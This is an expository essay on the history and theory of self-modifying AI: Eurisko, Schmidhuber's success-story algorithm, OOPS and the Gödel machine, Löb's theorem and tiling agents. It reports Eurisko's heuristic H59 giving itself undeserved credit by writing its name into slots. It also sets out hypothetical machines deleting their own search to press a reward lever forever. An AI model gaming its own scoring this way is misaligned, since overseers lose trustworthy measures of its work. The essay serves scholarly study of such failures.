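Protecting the code may not be enough. As Lenat described it, H59 wrote a name in a slot, as heuristics normally do, without rewriting any code. To stop this, the protected code would have to fill in the slot itself, using its own log of which heuristic was running when each concept appeared. Even then, a heuristic could make many trivial variations of a valuable concept, and the log would correctly list it as their creator. The heuristic would gain undeserved credit if the program scored the variations too highly.

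Another heuristic was an instruction to delete all the heuristics that Eurisko had created, on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko had created this one too, so it applied to itself. This was not a paradox, because Eurisko only had to delete a list of items, one of which contained the instruction. That heuristic was among the first Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

Lenat called this lucky. If there had been a hundred such heuristics and Eurisko had deleted them in random order, it would have lost about fifty on average before reaching the one responsible. Unlike the trick with the discoverers' names, this failure depended on information about the program, because Eurisko had to identify which heuristics it had created. Solomonoff's machine has no use for such information, so not being told would have helped in this case.

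### How far to trust the reports

Nearly everything known about Eurisko's behavior comes from Lenat, including much of what Johnson wrote. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's earlier program, as an example of research built on impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Their complaint applies at least as strongly to Eurisko, whose code outsiders could not examine. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a success for its novel behavior but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results.

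Ken Haase of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was more favorable. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), he praised Lenat for returning to AM's failures when most researchers abandoned a program after a few good examples. Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko were also detailed enough that Haase had rebuilt parts of both programs from them.

Haase's work suggests another reason why AM stopped making discoveries. One of its heuristics replaced every item in a list with the same token, T, so that all lists of three items became "T, T, T". Lenat named the results "numbers", and AM went on to discover arithmetic with them. But the heuristic worked by comparing lists that differed in simple ways, and its results had too little structure for it to use again, so AM applied it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts to make others.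 Solomonoff had wanted the same property in 1956, when he planned a machine whose tools were made of the same material as its products.

Lenat said in later years that he had not kept a copy of AM or Eurisko. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the files in a Stanford archive in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. A password had protected them while he was alive. seveno4's code repository *EURISKO* provides a version that runs, almost unchanged, on a revived form of the Lisp system Lenat used. The recovered code should settle any suspicion that Eurisko never existed, but it does not confirm the story of H59 or show how much Eurisko contributed to the winning fleets, which came out of long runs that Lenat edited by hand.

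The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, describes Eurisko as one of the first recursively self-improving systems. The rules it derived from its mistake with H12 support that description. But dividing heuristics into small slots made such rules possible, and Lenat began that work himself. Eurisko later proposed some new slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

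## Schmidhuber's self-modifying learners, 1994 to 2004

Eurisko depended on Lenat's daily corrections. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, wanted a learner that needed no such supervisor. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), he described a system that can change how it learns, but keeps a change only as long as rewards have come in faster since the change than before it. A short routine that the system cannot alter makes this comparison and reverses the changes that fail.

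Schmidhuber and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, later named the routine the success-story algorithm. He then published a different design, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), in which the beginning of a program can redirect the search for the rest of it.

### Learning instructions inside the policy

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) described a simple version of the first design in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. The learner's *policy* is a table that gives the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 6 for each of 50 program cells. The learner draws a number for the current cell and carries out the instruction with that number. If the instruction needs arguments, such as the locations of two numbers to add, the learner draws them from the next cells in the same way. At first all seven numbers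 are equally likely, so the learner behaves at random.

Five of the seven instructions add, subtract, multiply, copy a number, or jump back to the first cell. The sixth, IncProb, raises one probability in the table by 15% and rescales the others for that cell. The seventh, EndSelfMod, ends a series of such changes and switches IncProb off until the learner has received a certain number of further rewards.

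The policy therefore influences its own revision. The learner changes its table by drawing the instruction IncProb, and the table determines how often that happens. IncProb can also raise its own probability, and a series of instructions can calculate which entry to change. The design has no separate level for learning to learn, so it avoids a regress of improvers.

The 1994 version has an extra instruction that copies a probability from the table into working memory, where the learner can calculate with it. The learner can therefore look up how likely it is to do something and act on the answer, whereas Solomonoff's machine did not use information about itself. This causes no contradiction, because the learner handles the probability like any other number.

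A learner that edits itself can lose the ability to make further edits. To prevent this, Schmidhuber and colleagues kept every probability at or above 0.001, so the learner always had some chance of drawing IncProb.

### Checkpoints and the test

A learner that changes itself thousands of times needs a way to tell which changes deserve credit for a later success. Schmidhuber objected that using Levin search to find better probability distributions, as Solomonoff had suggested, "just defers the credit assignment problem to the meta-level". The learner would still need a way to judge the new distributions. Schmidhuber instead credited each change with the learner's average reward per unit of time after that change.

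Before IncProb alters a cell, the learner saves the cell's old probabilities on a *stack*, a list from which it can remove only the latest item. From time to time the success-story algorithm runs, and it finishes by adding a checkpoint to the stack. A checkpoint records the time and the total reward so far. Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to time *t*. Let *c* be the time of the latest checkpoint and *b* the time of the one before it, or zero if there is none. The changes since *c* survive if

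(*R*(*t*) − *R*(*c*)) / (*t* − *c*) > (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*b*)) / (*t* − *b*).

In words, the average reward per unit of time since *c* must be higher than the average since *b*. If it is, the algorithm adds a new checkpoint and the learner continues. If not, the algorithm restores the probabilities that the learner has saved since *c*, removes that checkpoint, and applies the same test to the next pair down.

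The average since *b* covers both the stretch from *b* to *c* and the stretch after *c*, so the condition holds exactly when the learner earned reward faster after *c* than between *b* and *c*.

An invented history shows the test at work. The learner makes change A just after minute 100 and change B just after minute 200.

| Minute | Total reward | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The learner starts |
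| 100 | 10 | First checkpoint, then change A |
| 200 | 30 | Test of A, second checkpoint, then change B |
| 300 | 42 | Test of B, then of A again |

At minute 200, the learner has earned 20 points in the 100 minutes since the first checkpoint, or 0.20 per minute. Its average since the start is 30/200 = 0.15 per minute, so the learner keeps change A.

At minute 300, the learner has earned 12 points in the 100 minutes since the second checkpoint, or 0.12 per minute, and 32 points in the 200 minutes since the first, or 0.16 per minute. Change B fails because the rate since the second checkpoint is lower, so the algorithm restores the old probabilities. It then tests change A again. The average since A is 0.16 and the average since the start is 42/300 = 0.14, so A stays.

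The algorithm undid B even though the learner earned more with it than it had before A, because B had to improve on what the learner had already achieved with A. The results after B also counted toward A's average, lowering it from 0.20 to 0.16. If B had been a success, it would have raised that average. A change that makes later changes better can therefore survive because of what the learner earns after those later changes, so the test can favor improvements in learning itself.

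A later test can undo any change. If the learner earned nothing after minute 300, the average since A would fall to 32/320 = 0.10 at minute 420. That is no better than the average before A, so the next test would undo A.

The clock never stops or resets, so a learner that spends too long modifying itself receives less reward per minute. Solomonoff's code-length test does not measure time.

### Learning to compute an eighth power

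Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the learner on five functions of increasing difficulty: *x* + *y*, then *x* + *y* − *z*, then the second, fourth and eighth powers of *x* + *y* − *z*. In each trial, they put random numbers into three memory cells and gave a reward of 1 if another cell held the correct answer to within 0.0001. They introduced harder functions gradually, raising the share of the next function by one percentage point whenever the learner's rate of reward had risen enough over the last two trials.

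After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the eighth power almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracted *y* from *z*, subtracted the result from *x*, squared three times and jumped back to the start. The learner had changed its probabilities about 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those changes were still on the stack.

The five arithmetic instructions take up 20 cells with seven options each, so there are 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, ways to fill them. The researchers estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials, so by that estimate the learner was a billion times faster.

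Most of that factor probably comes from the order of the tasks. Each function needs only one more instruction than the last, and there are 7⁴ = 2,401 ways to write an instruction with three arguments. A search that stored each solved program and tried every possible next instruction would need at most 5 × 2,401 = 12,005 attempts. The learner needed thousands of times as many trials, partly because it could retain a success only by happening to raise the right probabilities. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can build a working program by modifying itself, but not that it can do so efficiently.

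The learner used IncProb much more often soon after the start, and less often near the end, when there was little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues saw this as a possible sign that the learner was also getting better at learning, but said it was difficult to establish how far it was using self-modification to learn how to modify itself.

The 1994 experiments are similar. In one, the learner had to write the correct numbers into 30 variables. At one point it had 167 surviving changes, five of which altered the probability of an instruction that raises probabilities. In another, the learner had to cross a small grid with obstacles. It took an average of 12,637 time steps to reach the goal with self-modification switched off, compared with 79.7 by the end with it switched on.

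The comparison on the grid shows clearly that the changes made the learner better at its task. No comparison tested whether it also got better at making changes. That would require, for example, giving an old policy and a new one the same unfamiliar task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the 1994 system as an early recursive self-improving agent, which fits its design better than its measured results.

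### What undoing adds

A second experiment in the 1997 paper measured the effect of undoing changes. The learner used Levin search to find routes through a maze, and after each success a fixed rule raised the probabilities of the instructions in the solution. The learner first had to find four of the maze's seven goals, then five, then six, then all seven. It needed 873,000 steps in total with the success-story algorithm and 1,820,000 without it, even though the researchers had chosen the best learning rate for each version.

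The largest gain came after the fifth goal. The shortest route program for that goal had no jump instruction at the end, so the update made a jump there less likely. But the best program for the sixth goal needed one. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the earlier updates, and jumps became more likely again. At the end of the run, 63 changes were still in force, compared with 996 in the version that never undid any.

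In Solomonoff's system, a bad update can slow down the search for a fix. Schmidhuber's learner avoids this problem because it can restore the old probabilities from the stack without searching.

### A test that looks only at past reward

The success-story algorithm removes much of the circularity in judging a change. The reward comes from outside the learner, and no instruction can write to the reward total, the stack or the algorithm. The learner therefore cannot give itself credit as Eurisko's H59 did. It can use EndSelfMod to postpone a test, but the time spent waiting counts against it.

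The learner also avoids the mistake of the two-method puzzle program, which rejected a faster order without trying it. If each puzzle earned one point, a learner that tried that order would raise its reward from 0.71 to 0.83 points per minute, and the test would keep the change.

A single trial of a change is still weak evidence that it helped, because conditions may have changed too. Suppose that in the invented history the tasks became easier at minute 100, and that the original policy would have earned 0.30 points per minute from then on. Change A, which earned 0.20, was therefore harmful. The test keeps it anyway, because 0.20 is more than the earlier 0.10 and the learner has no measurement of what it would have earned without the change.

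Schmidhuber accepted this, writing that the system never has proof that a change caused a higher reward, and that an apparent success may be a fluke. He replied that a learner without further knowledge of its environment can rely only on its experience, and that later changes can make up for a harmful one. This is a fair defense of the test as a rule of thumb, but it also means that "useful" changes, in his sense, are only those followed by faster reward.

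The test also takes no account of what is likely to happen next. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) gives the example of an agent that may open one of two boxes in trial *n*, the left containing 100*n* Swiss francs and the right 2ⁿ. The left box is the better choice for nine trials, but in the tenth it holds 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024. By the twentieth, the left box holds 2,000 francs and the right one more than a million. An agent that worked out the pattern would switch in time, unlike one that keeps choosing the box that has paid best so far.

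The success-story algorithm handles these boxes badly for another reason. An agent that always opens the left box earns more in each trial than in the last. If trials take equally long, any change that doesn't alter this behavior will pass the test, even if the change has no effect. The agent would notice the right box only if it happened to open that box late enough.

### OOPS: a prefix that changes its own continuation

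The learner in the maze used a rule that people had fixed to raise the probabilities of successful instructions, and some of its updates made later searches slower. Schmidhuber designed OOPS to overcome both problems. OOPS receives a series of tasks and uses a form of Levin search to find a program that solves them.

OOPS builds each program one instruction at a time, running the part it has so far, called a *prefix*, before choosing the next instruction. When the prefix needs another instruction, the search tries the possible ones in turn. As it runs, the prefix can change the probabilities of the instructions that may follow it, which changes how much time the search gives to each continuation.

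One instruction that does this is boostq. Schmidhuber's experiments use 73 instructions. If each starts with a weight of 1, each has a probability of 1/73, or about 0.014. boostq takes the number of an earlier solution and adds 73 to the weight of every instruction in that solution. If the solution contains five different instructions, each of them has a weight of 74 out of a total of 438, so its probability rises to about 0.17. The probability of every other instruction falls to about 0.002.

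A prefix can also compute new probabilities in more elaborate ways, so finding a better way to search is part of finding a program. As in the 1994 design, learning to learn does not happen at a separate level.

These changes are temporary, because when the search abandons a prefix, it restores the old probabilities and everything else in memory that the prefix altered. A prefix that misdirects the search therefore wastes only its own share of the time, whereas in the 1994 design a bad change affects everything the learner does until a test removes it.

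### Frozen programs and the division of time

When a program solves the current task, OOPS freezes it by storing it where no later program can overwrite it. Later programs can run a frozen program, or copy it, edit the copy and run that. An error in the copy cannot damage the original.

Freezing also saves a lot of testing. Suppose a frozen program solves the first five tasks. It finishes each of them without needing another instruction, so instructions that the search adds to the end don't affect those tasks. The search therefore has to test the longer program only on the sixth task.

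OOPS spends half its time extending the latest successful program in this way and the other half on fresh programs, which it has to test on all the tasks so far. If neither half produces a solution, it doubles the time limit and tries again. The search for fresh programs protects OOPS from an early solution that is a poor basis for later ones.

Schmidhuber claimed that OOPS is at most about eight times slower than the optimum, in the narrow sense of *t*/*p*, a solution's running time divided by its probability. The factor of eight is the product of a factor of two for dividing time between the two searches, another two for repeatedly doubling the limit, and up to two more for restoring memory.

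As in Solomonoff's bound, the factor for doubling should be four rather than two, which makes the total about 16. On real computers, Schmidhuber expected the total factor to stay below about 100.

The guarantee covers how OOPS uses its probabilities, and leaves open whether they are any good.

### The Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller towards the top. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks.

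A short recursive program can produce all these moves. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of the largest. Moving *n* − 1 disks is a smaller version of the same problem. OOPS searches for programs rather than sequences of moves, so the program it needs for 30 disks can be as short as the one for three.

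Without training, OOPS could not solve the puzzle with more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks before the puzzle. In task *n*, it had to write *n* ones followed by *n* twos.

OOPS solved the first five of these by repeatedly extending its first program, which grew to 26 clumsy instructions. On the sixth, its search for new programs succeeded before its search for extensions, finding five instructions that define a recursive procedure. That program solved the remaining 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. The whole series took about seven hours on an ordinary PC.

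OOPS then moved on to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. It solved the puzzle with one disk almost at once, but needed more than a day for two. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle for three disks and also worked for any other number. After about four days, OOPS had tested 94 billion prefixes and solved all 60 tasks, including the puzzle with 30 disks.

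The first three of the ten instructions produce the number 3, subtract 1, and apply boostq to frozen program number 2, the recursive solution to the easier tasks. This makes the search more likely to try the instructions for defining, calling and ending a recursive procedure. The other seven instructions solve the puzzle, and four of them are instructions of this kind.

Schmidhuber calculated that the complete program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without the boost from the first three instructions, the seven that solve the task would have had a probability of only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. He concluded that the earlier tasks had made the search about 1,000 times faster, reducing it from several years to a few days, though his probabilities give a factor of about 2,000. Both factors are calculated, since nobody ran the slower search to compare.

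### What Schmidhuber had built in

Schmidhuber made clear that he had given OOPS a lot of help. He represented the pegs by the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and supplied the number of disks. He also added instructions for moving a disk and for exchanging the roles of two pegs, the operations the recursive solution needs. The instructions for building recursive procedures handled counting down and stopping at zero, so OOPS did not have to discover these steps.

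He had also raised the probabilities of six instructions by hand before the Hanoi tasks began. These included boostq, the two instructions that produce its argument (the number 2), and two that the solution uses to refer to the puzzle's special operations.

The shortcut worked only because of these settings. If all 73 instructions had started with equal weights, the ten-instruction program would have had a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ by the same rules, compared with 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the seven working instructions alone. The detour through boostq would have made the solution thousands of times harder to find.

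OOPS found that changing its probabilities could help with the puzzle, and nobody specified which earlier program it should use. But it found this within days because Schmidhuber had already made that kind of change easy to find. Earlier solutions also rarely helped with later tasks. The first five did not help the search for the recursive solution to the easier tasks.

A program one instruction longer would have taken OOPS about 12 times as long to find, even if that instruction's probability had been raised, so the search would have lasted weeks instead of days. Ren and colleagues give a similar reason why early self-improving systems did not scale: they had to search huge spaces of low-level code or neural network weights. Current systems can use language models to propose changes that are far more likely to make sense.

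### What OOPS cannot change

OOPS judges a program by running the complete program and checking whether it solves the tasks, so unlike the success-story algorithm, it doesn't have to decide whether a change to the search caused a success. The result of the check doesn't depend on how the search found the program, so a misleading change to the probabilities can delay a solution but can't make a wrong answer count as right.

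This works only for tasks with a reliable check, and only if OOPS can start each attempt from the same conditions. It can reset a simulated robot arm after every failed program, but may not be able to reset a real one. The success-story algorithm does not need resets, so it has to rely on weaker evidence.

OOPS also depends on someone to choose the tasks and put them in a useful order. It does not generate easier tasks to practice on when given only a hard one, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the hard task alone. It freezes any program that solves the current tasks, whether or not that program will help with later ones. As the frozen programs accumulate, useful code also becomes harder to find.

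Finally, no program can change the division of time, the doubling of limits or the rule for freezing. Schmidhuber calculated that even after OOPS has found the best possible program for every future task, it may go on spending up to three quarters of its time looking for a faster one. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines*, can rewrite even the part of its code that sets such rules if it first proves that the change is worthwhile.

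## The Gödel machine: rewriting the search itself, on condition of proof

The success-story algorithm evaluates a change by the rewards that follow it, and OOPS evaluates a program by running it. A machine with only one life cannot run every candidate because, as Schmidhuber pointed out, a full trial of one way of behaving could take its entire life. Before making a change, his Gödel machine searches for a proof that the change will increase its expected reward. It makes the change only if it finds one. The same condition applies to changes in the test that a proof has to pass, so none of the software is permanently fixed.

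### A solver, a proof searcher and axioms

The initial program has two parts that run side by side. The solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for a better program. It reasons from axioms, stored in the program, that cover several subjects besides ordinary arithmetic and probability:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the contents of memory.
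- **Initial program:** what memory contains at the start.
- **Environment:** what inputs the machine may receive in response to its outputs. These axioms can be vague, for example that some unknown computer program produces the inputs.
- **Rewards and costs:** for example, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- **Utility function:** what the machine should maximize, normally the expected total reward from now until the end of its life.

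The program therefore contains axioms that describe the program itself. This is not circular because, by Kleene's theorem, a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

One instruction turns the contents of chosen memory cells into a theorem, so that a proof can use facts the machine has observed. This creates a more practical problem, because some cells change while the machine reads them. The pointer to the current instruction, for example, moves with every step of the reading routine. The theorem-producing instruction therefore first checks whether the chosen cells will stay the same, and does nothing if they won't. It also attaches a time to the theorem. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine starts the instruction at step 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about what four cells contained at step 7,775,555.

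### One rewrite, from search to switch

The puzzle program can serve as the solver. Suppose it earns one point per puzzle, shares the processor equally with the proof searcher, and has 12,000 minutes left on the clock. Under the axioms, exactly one method works on each new puzzle: conversion with probability 1/2, splitting with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/8 each. Each attempt takes one minute of the solver's time, and solving puzzles is the only way to earn points.

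With conversion last, a puzzle takes 3.125 minutes on average, so the solver would solve about 1,920 puzzles in its half of the time. With conversion first and splitting second, the average is 1.875 minutes. A rewrite then goes as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. It goes through them by a form of Levin search.
2. One technique writes a short program, the *switchprog*, that would install the better order and shut down the proof searcher, leaving the whole processor to the solver.
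3. The technique builds a proof line by line. It can add only an axiom, an observed fact about memory, or a line that follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference, so it cannot write an invalid proof.
4. The technique calls an instruction that checks whether the latest line is a *target theorem*.
5. If it is, and there is still time before the moment *t*₁ named in the theorem, the machine sets a "switch bit" to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and runs the switchprog.

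The target theorem has the form

*u*(switch bit = 1 at *t*₁) > *u*(switch bit = 0 at *t*₁),

where *u* is the expected utility. The two sides start from the same situation except for that one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine goes on running its present program, including the proof searcher.

The proof is easy here. After the switch, the solver will finish about 12,000/1.875 = 6,400 puzzles. The axioms imply that no program can average less than 1.875 minutes per puzzle, so searching further would only waste time.

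### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is *globally optimal*, meaning that running the switchprog now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because the machine keeps searching if it doesn't switch, so the utility of not switching already accounts for every switchprog it would find later and how long it would take to find them.

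Suppose a technique first proposes a switchprog that puts splitting first and conversion second and also shuts down the searcher. A puzzle would then take 2.125 minutes, and the solver would solve about 5,650, nearly three times as many as before. A machine that compared only the old solver with the new one would accept this rewrite. But suppose the searcher, if left running, would find the best order after another 1,000 minutes. The solver would solve 160 puzzles during those minutes and 5,867 afterwards. That total of 6,027 is more than 5,650, so the target theorem is false for the proposed rewrite, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

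In the theorem, "globally optimal" is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the time left and the machine's proof searcher. A rewrite can be globally optimal even if a much better program exists, provided the searcher would never find that program or never find a proof of its value, because waiting for it would then have no utility.

The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not enough to ensure that a rewrite helps. Suppose trial and error actually works on half the puzzles and conversion on an eighth. The axioms are then consistent but false. The machine would still prove the same target theorem, install a poor order and shut down the search that might have corrected the mistake.

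If the axioms predict an input with certainty and a different one arrives, the machine can derive a contradiction and, from that, prove every target theorem. Schmidhuber noted that failed predictions need not cause this problem if they were assigned a probability below one.

Finding a proof may also take a very long time, because the constant factor in Levin search can be enormous. If a technique has 20 instructions, each chosen from 73 possibilities as in the OOPS experiments, the factor is about 2 × 10³⁷. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to reduce such factors, but it has to find the first rewrite with its original searcher.

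### What can change and what remains in force

Some rewrites leave most of the machine unchanged. They might give the solver a larger share of the processor, make the solver experiment with its environment, or alter the probabilities of the proof techniques. Other rewrites are drastic. If the best policy is to press a lever forever, the machine may delete all the code it doesn't need for that, including its proof searcher. If the machine is expected to run for 100 years, it may prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

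A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the present one. It therefore can't switch functions just to give itself huge rewards for nothing, the way Eurisko's H59 gave itself credit. The programmers' original function keeps its influence, because each new function must be proved better according to the one before it. The axioms persist in a similar way. A machine may never get rid of a false axiom, because any argument for replacing it would start from that axiom.

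*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by restating the Gödel machine with the axioms and utility function as read-only data. In Schmidhuber's version, the software cannot alter the clock, the cells that receive inputs, or the rule that takes the hardware from one state to the next.

Schmidhuber answers the regress of improvers by collapsing all the levels into one. A proof of a target theorem covers the present change's effects on all later changes, so the machine needs no further level to check those effects. But this requires the machine to prove something about changes it has not yet found.

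A less drastic rewrite of the puzzle program shows the difficulty. It puts splitting first and conversion second but keeps the searcher running. During the next 1,000 minutes the solver would solve 235 puzzles instead of 160, and the machine would then adopt the best order as before. In such a small case, the machine might work out exactly what its searcher will do. Usually it can't, because predicting the result of a long search takes about as much work as the search. It then needs a general argument that the searcher will accept only changes it has proved to be good, and that whatever it proves is true, but it cannot prove the second part.

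### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the sentence φ". Proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so a sentence of arithmetic can state that T proves φ. Write □φ for that sentence. M. H. Löb proved in 1955 that

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

If T proves the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a sentence would be correct only if it can prove the sentence itself.

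The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built with the same trick as the program that prints its own text. L is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then φ", written □L → φ.

1. If T proves L, it also proves □L → φ. It proves □L too, because it can check the proof of L. Together these give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □L → □φ.
2. We assumed that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Therefore T ⊢ □L → φ.
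3. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
4. T can check that proof, so T ⊢ □L. With step 2, T ⊢ φ.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove this, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Certifying a whole class of T's results at once requires a substantially stronger system, as *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) points out.

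### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked out what this means for self-modification. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), they studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalize such agents fails, and called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

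*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a compact version. The agent has a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the designers don't fully trust suggests other actions, each with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is invalid. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as the fallback.

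Now suppose the suggested action is to build a successor of the same design. To approve it by the same reasoning, the agent has to prove that if T proves an action to be at least as good as the fallback, the action really is at least as good. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove this for every action, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, and the agent could justify anything. If T is sound, the agent cannot prove what it needs, so it cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously harmless rewrite.

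In these terms, a Gödel machine is an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that it meets the same obstacle when it considers a successor that uses the same axioms. It also has trouble with the other side of the target theorem, the value of not switching. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its searcher could find a "proof" for any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine can't rule out that not switching would lead to this result, so it can't prove that switching is better.

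The puzzle machine avoided both problems because its rewrite ended the search and immediately reached the highest rate of reward that the axioms allow. Without such a limit, even one of Schmidhuber's simplest examples is doubtful. He thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they justify are real improvements, which the machine cannot prove in general. The proof would be easier if the time saved went to the solver instead.

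None of this refutes the optimality theorem, but the theorem covers only rewrites whose value the machine proves, and there may be very few of those. Schmidhuber had accepted that the machine would ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and replied that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This reply is unconvincing here, because a person who believes the axioms can see that a faster machine with the same axioms is just as reliable. People also improve software every day without proving anything.

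He had a better reply to a related worry about undecidable questions. He argued that a machine with a limited life deals with only a limited number of events, so it needs to rely only on proofs short enough for its successor to find. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It uses a self-referring program to show that no procedure can certify improvements correctly in every case, and finds an exception only in restricted settings, with bounded evaluation and finitely many proposals. These limits remove the logical barrier but may leave a great deal of work. The most direct method, checking every proof the successor could find, would take the old machine at least as long as the successor's own search.

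### The button that nobody presses

An agent that assumes its successors' proofs are correct can put off its goal forever, as Fallenstein and Soares described. In their example, an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it may wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

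They call this the *procrastination paradox*. It can arise whenever an agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough, even if the agent does not use formal proofs. An agent that reasons from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it falls back on pressing the button. A good solution to the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

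### Chains of weaker systems

An agent can certify a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument.

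Each agent here can justify its successor, but the successors get weaker, whereas the theorem provers that kept adding consistency axioms built stronger successors without being able to prove that the added axioms were true. The designers could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and have a million rewrites, which may be enough in practice. Fallenstein and Soares still found this unsatisfying, because the number of rewrites depends on an arbitrary choice at the start and because they thought an agent should not have to give up axioms to improve.

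Fallenstein had found an infinite chain of systems, each of which proves only truths and certifies the next one's proofs of a certain kind of sentence. These sentences have the form "for every time *t*, such-and-such holds up to *t*", where a program can check each case. "The AI never destroys the world" is an example.

"Somebody will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no single moment without a press refutes it, so the reasoning behind the procrastination paradox fails here. Fallenstein and Soares showed that a comparison of expected rewards can take the required form if later rewards count for less and a program can compute the quantities involved. An agent using this chain can then justify rewrites indefinitely, though it still relies on a series of systems instead of one that certifies itself. They could not get their proof to work for Gödel machines, and they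 left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

### Probabilities in place of certainty

Most decisions do not require proof. An agent that needs only to be fairly confident in its successor's conclusions does not have to prove that they are always true. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch some first results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

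Avoiding the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem does not guarantee good decisions. An earlier system designed by Paul Christiano and others used probabilities to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

*Logical Induction* (2016) gives the most developed theory of probabilistic self-trust. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it calculates further. The reasoner treats these probabilities as prices for bets on the sentences, and sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

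Let P*ₙ*(φ) be the probability the reasoner assigns to φ on day *n*, and let *m* be a later day. One theorem states that, as *n* grows, P*ₙ*(φ) approaches the value the reasoner expects P*ₘ*(φ) to have. So, in the limit, the reasoner does not expect its probability to rise or fall.

A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its future opinions. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 50% today and thinks tomorrow's figure is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average is 50%, as the theorem requires. But the reasoner might also believe that φ is true exactly if tomorrow's figure is 10%, so that its future opinion is always wrong. A further theorem rules this out in the long run. Roughly, the reasoner's present probability for φ, conditional on P*ₘ*(φ) being above some number *p*, is at least *p*.

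The supposition has to be slightly imprecise. Let φ be the sentence "on day *m*, the probability of φ is at most 1/2". If that probability is above 1/2, φ is false, so nobody should defer to that probability. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, the theorem therefore gives the reasoner access to its future probabilities only with limited precision.

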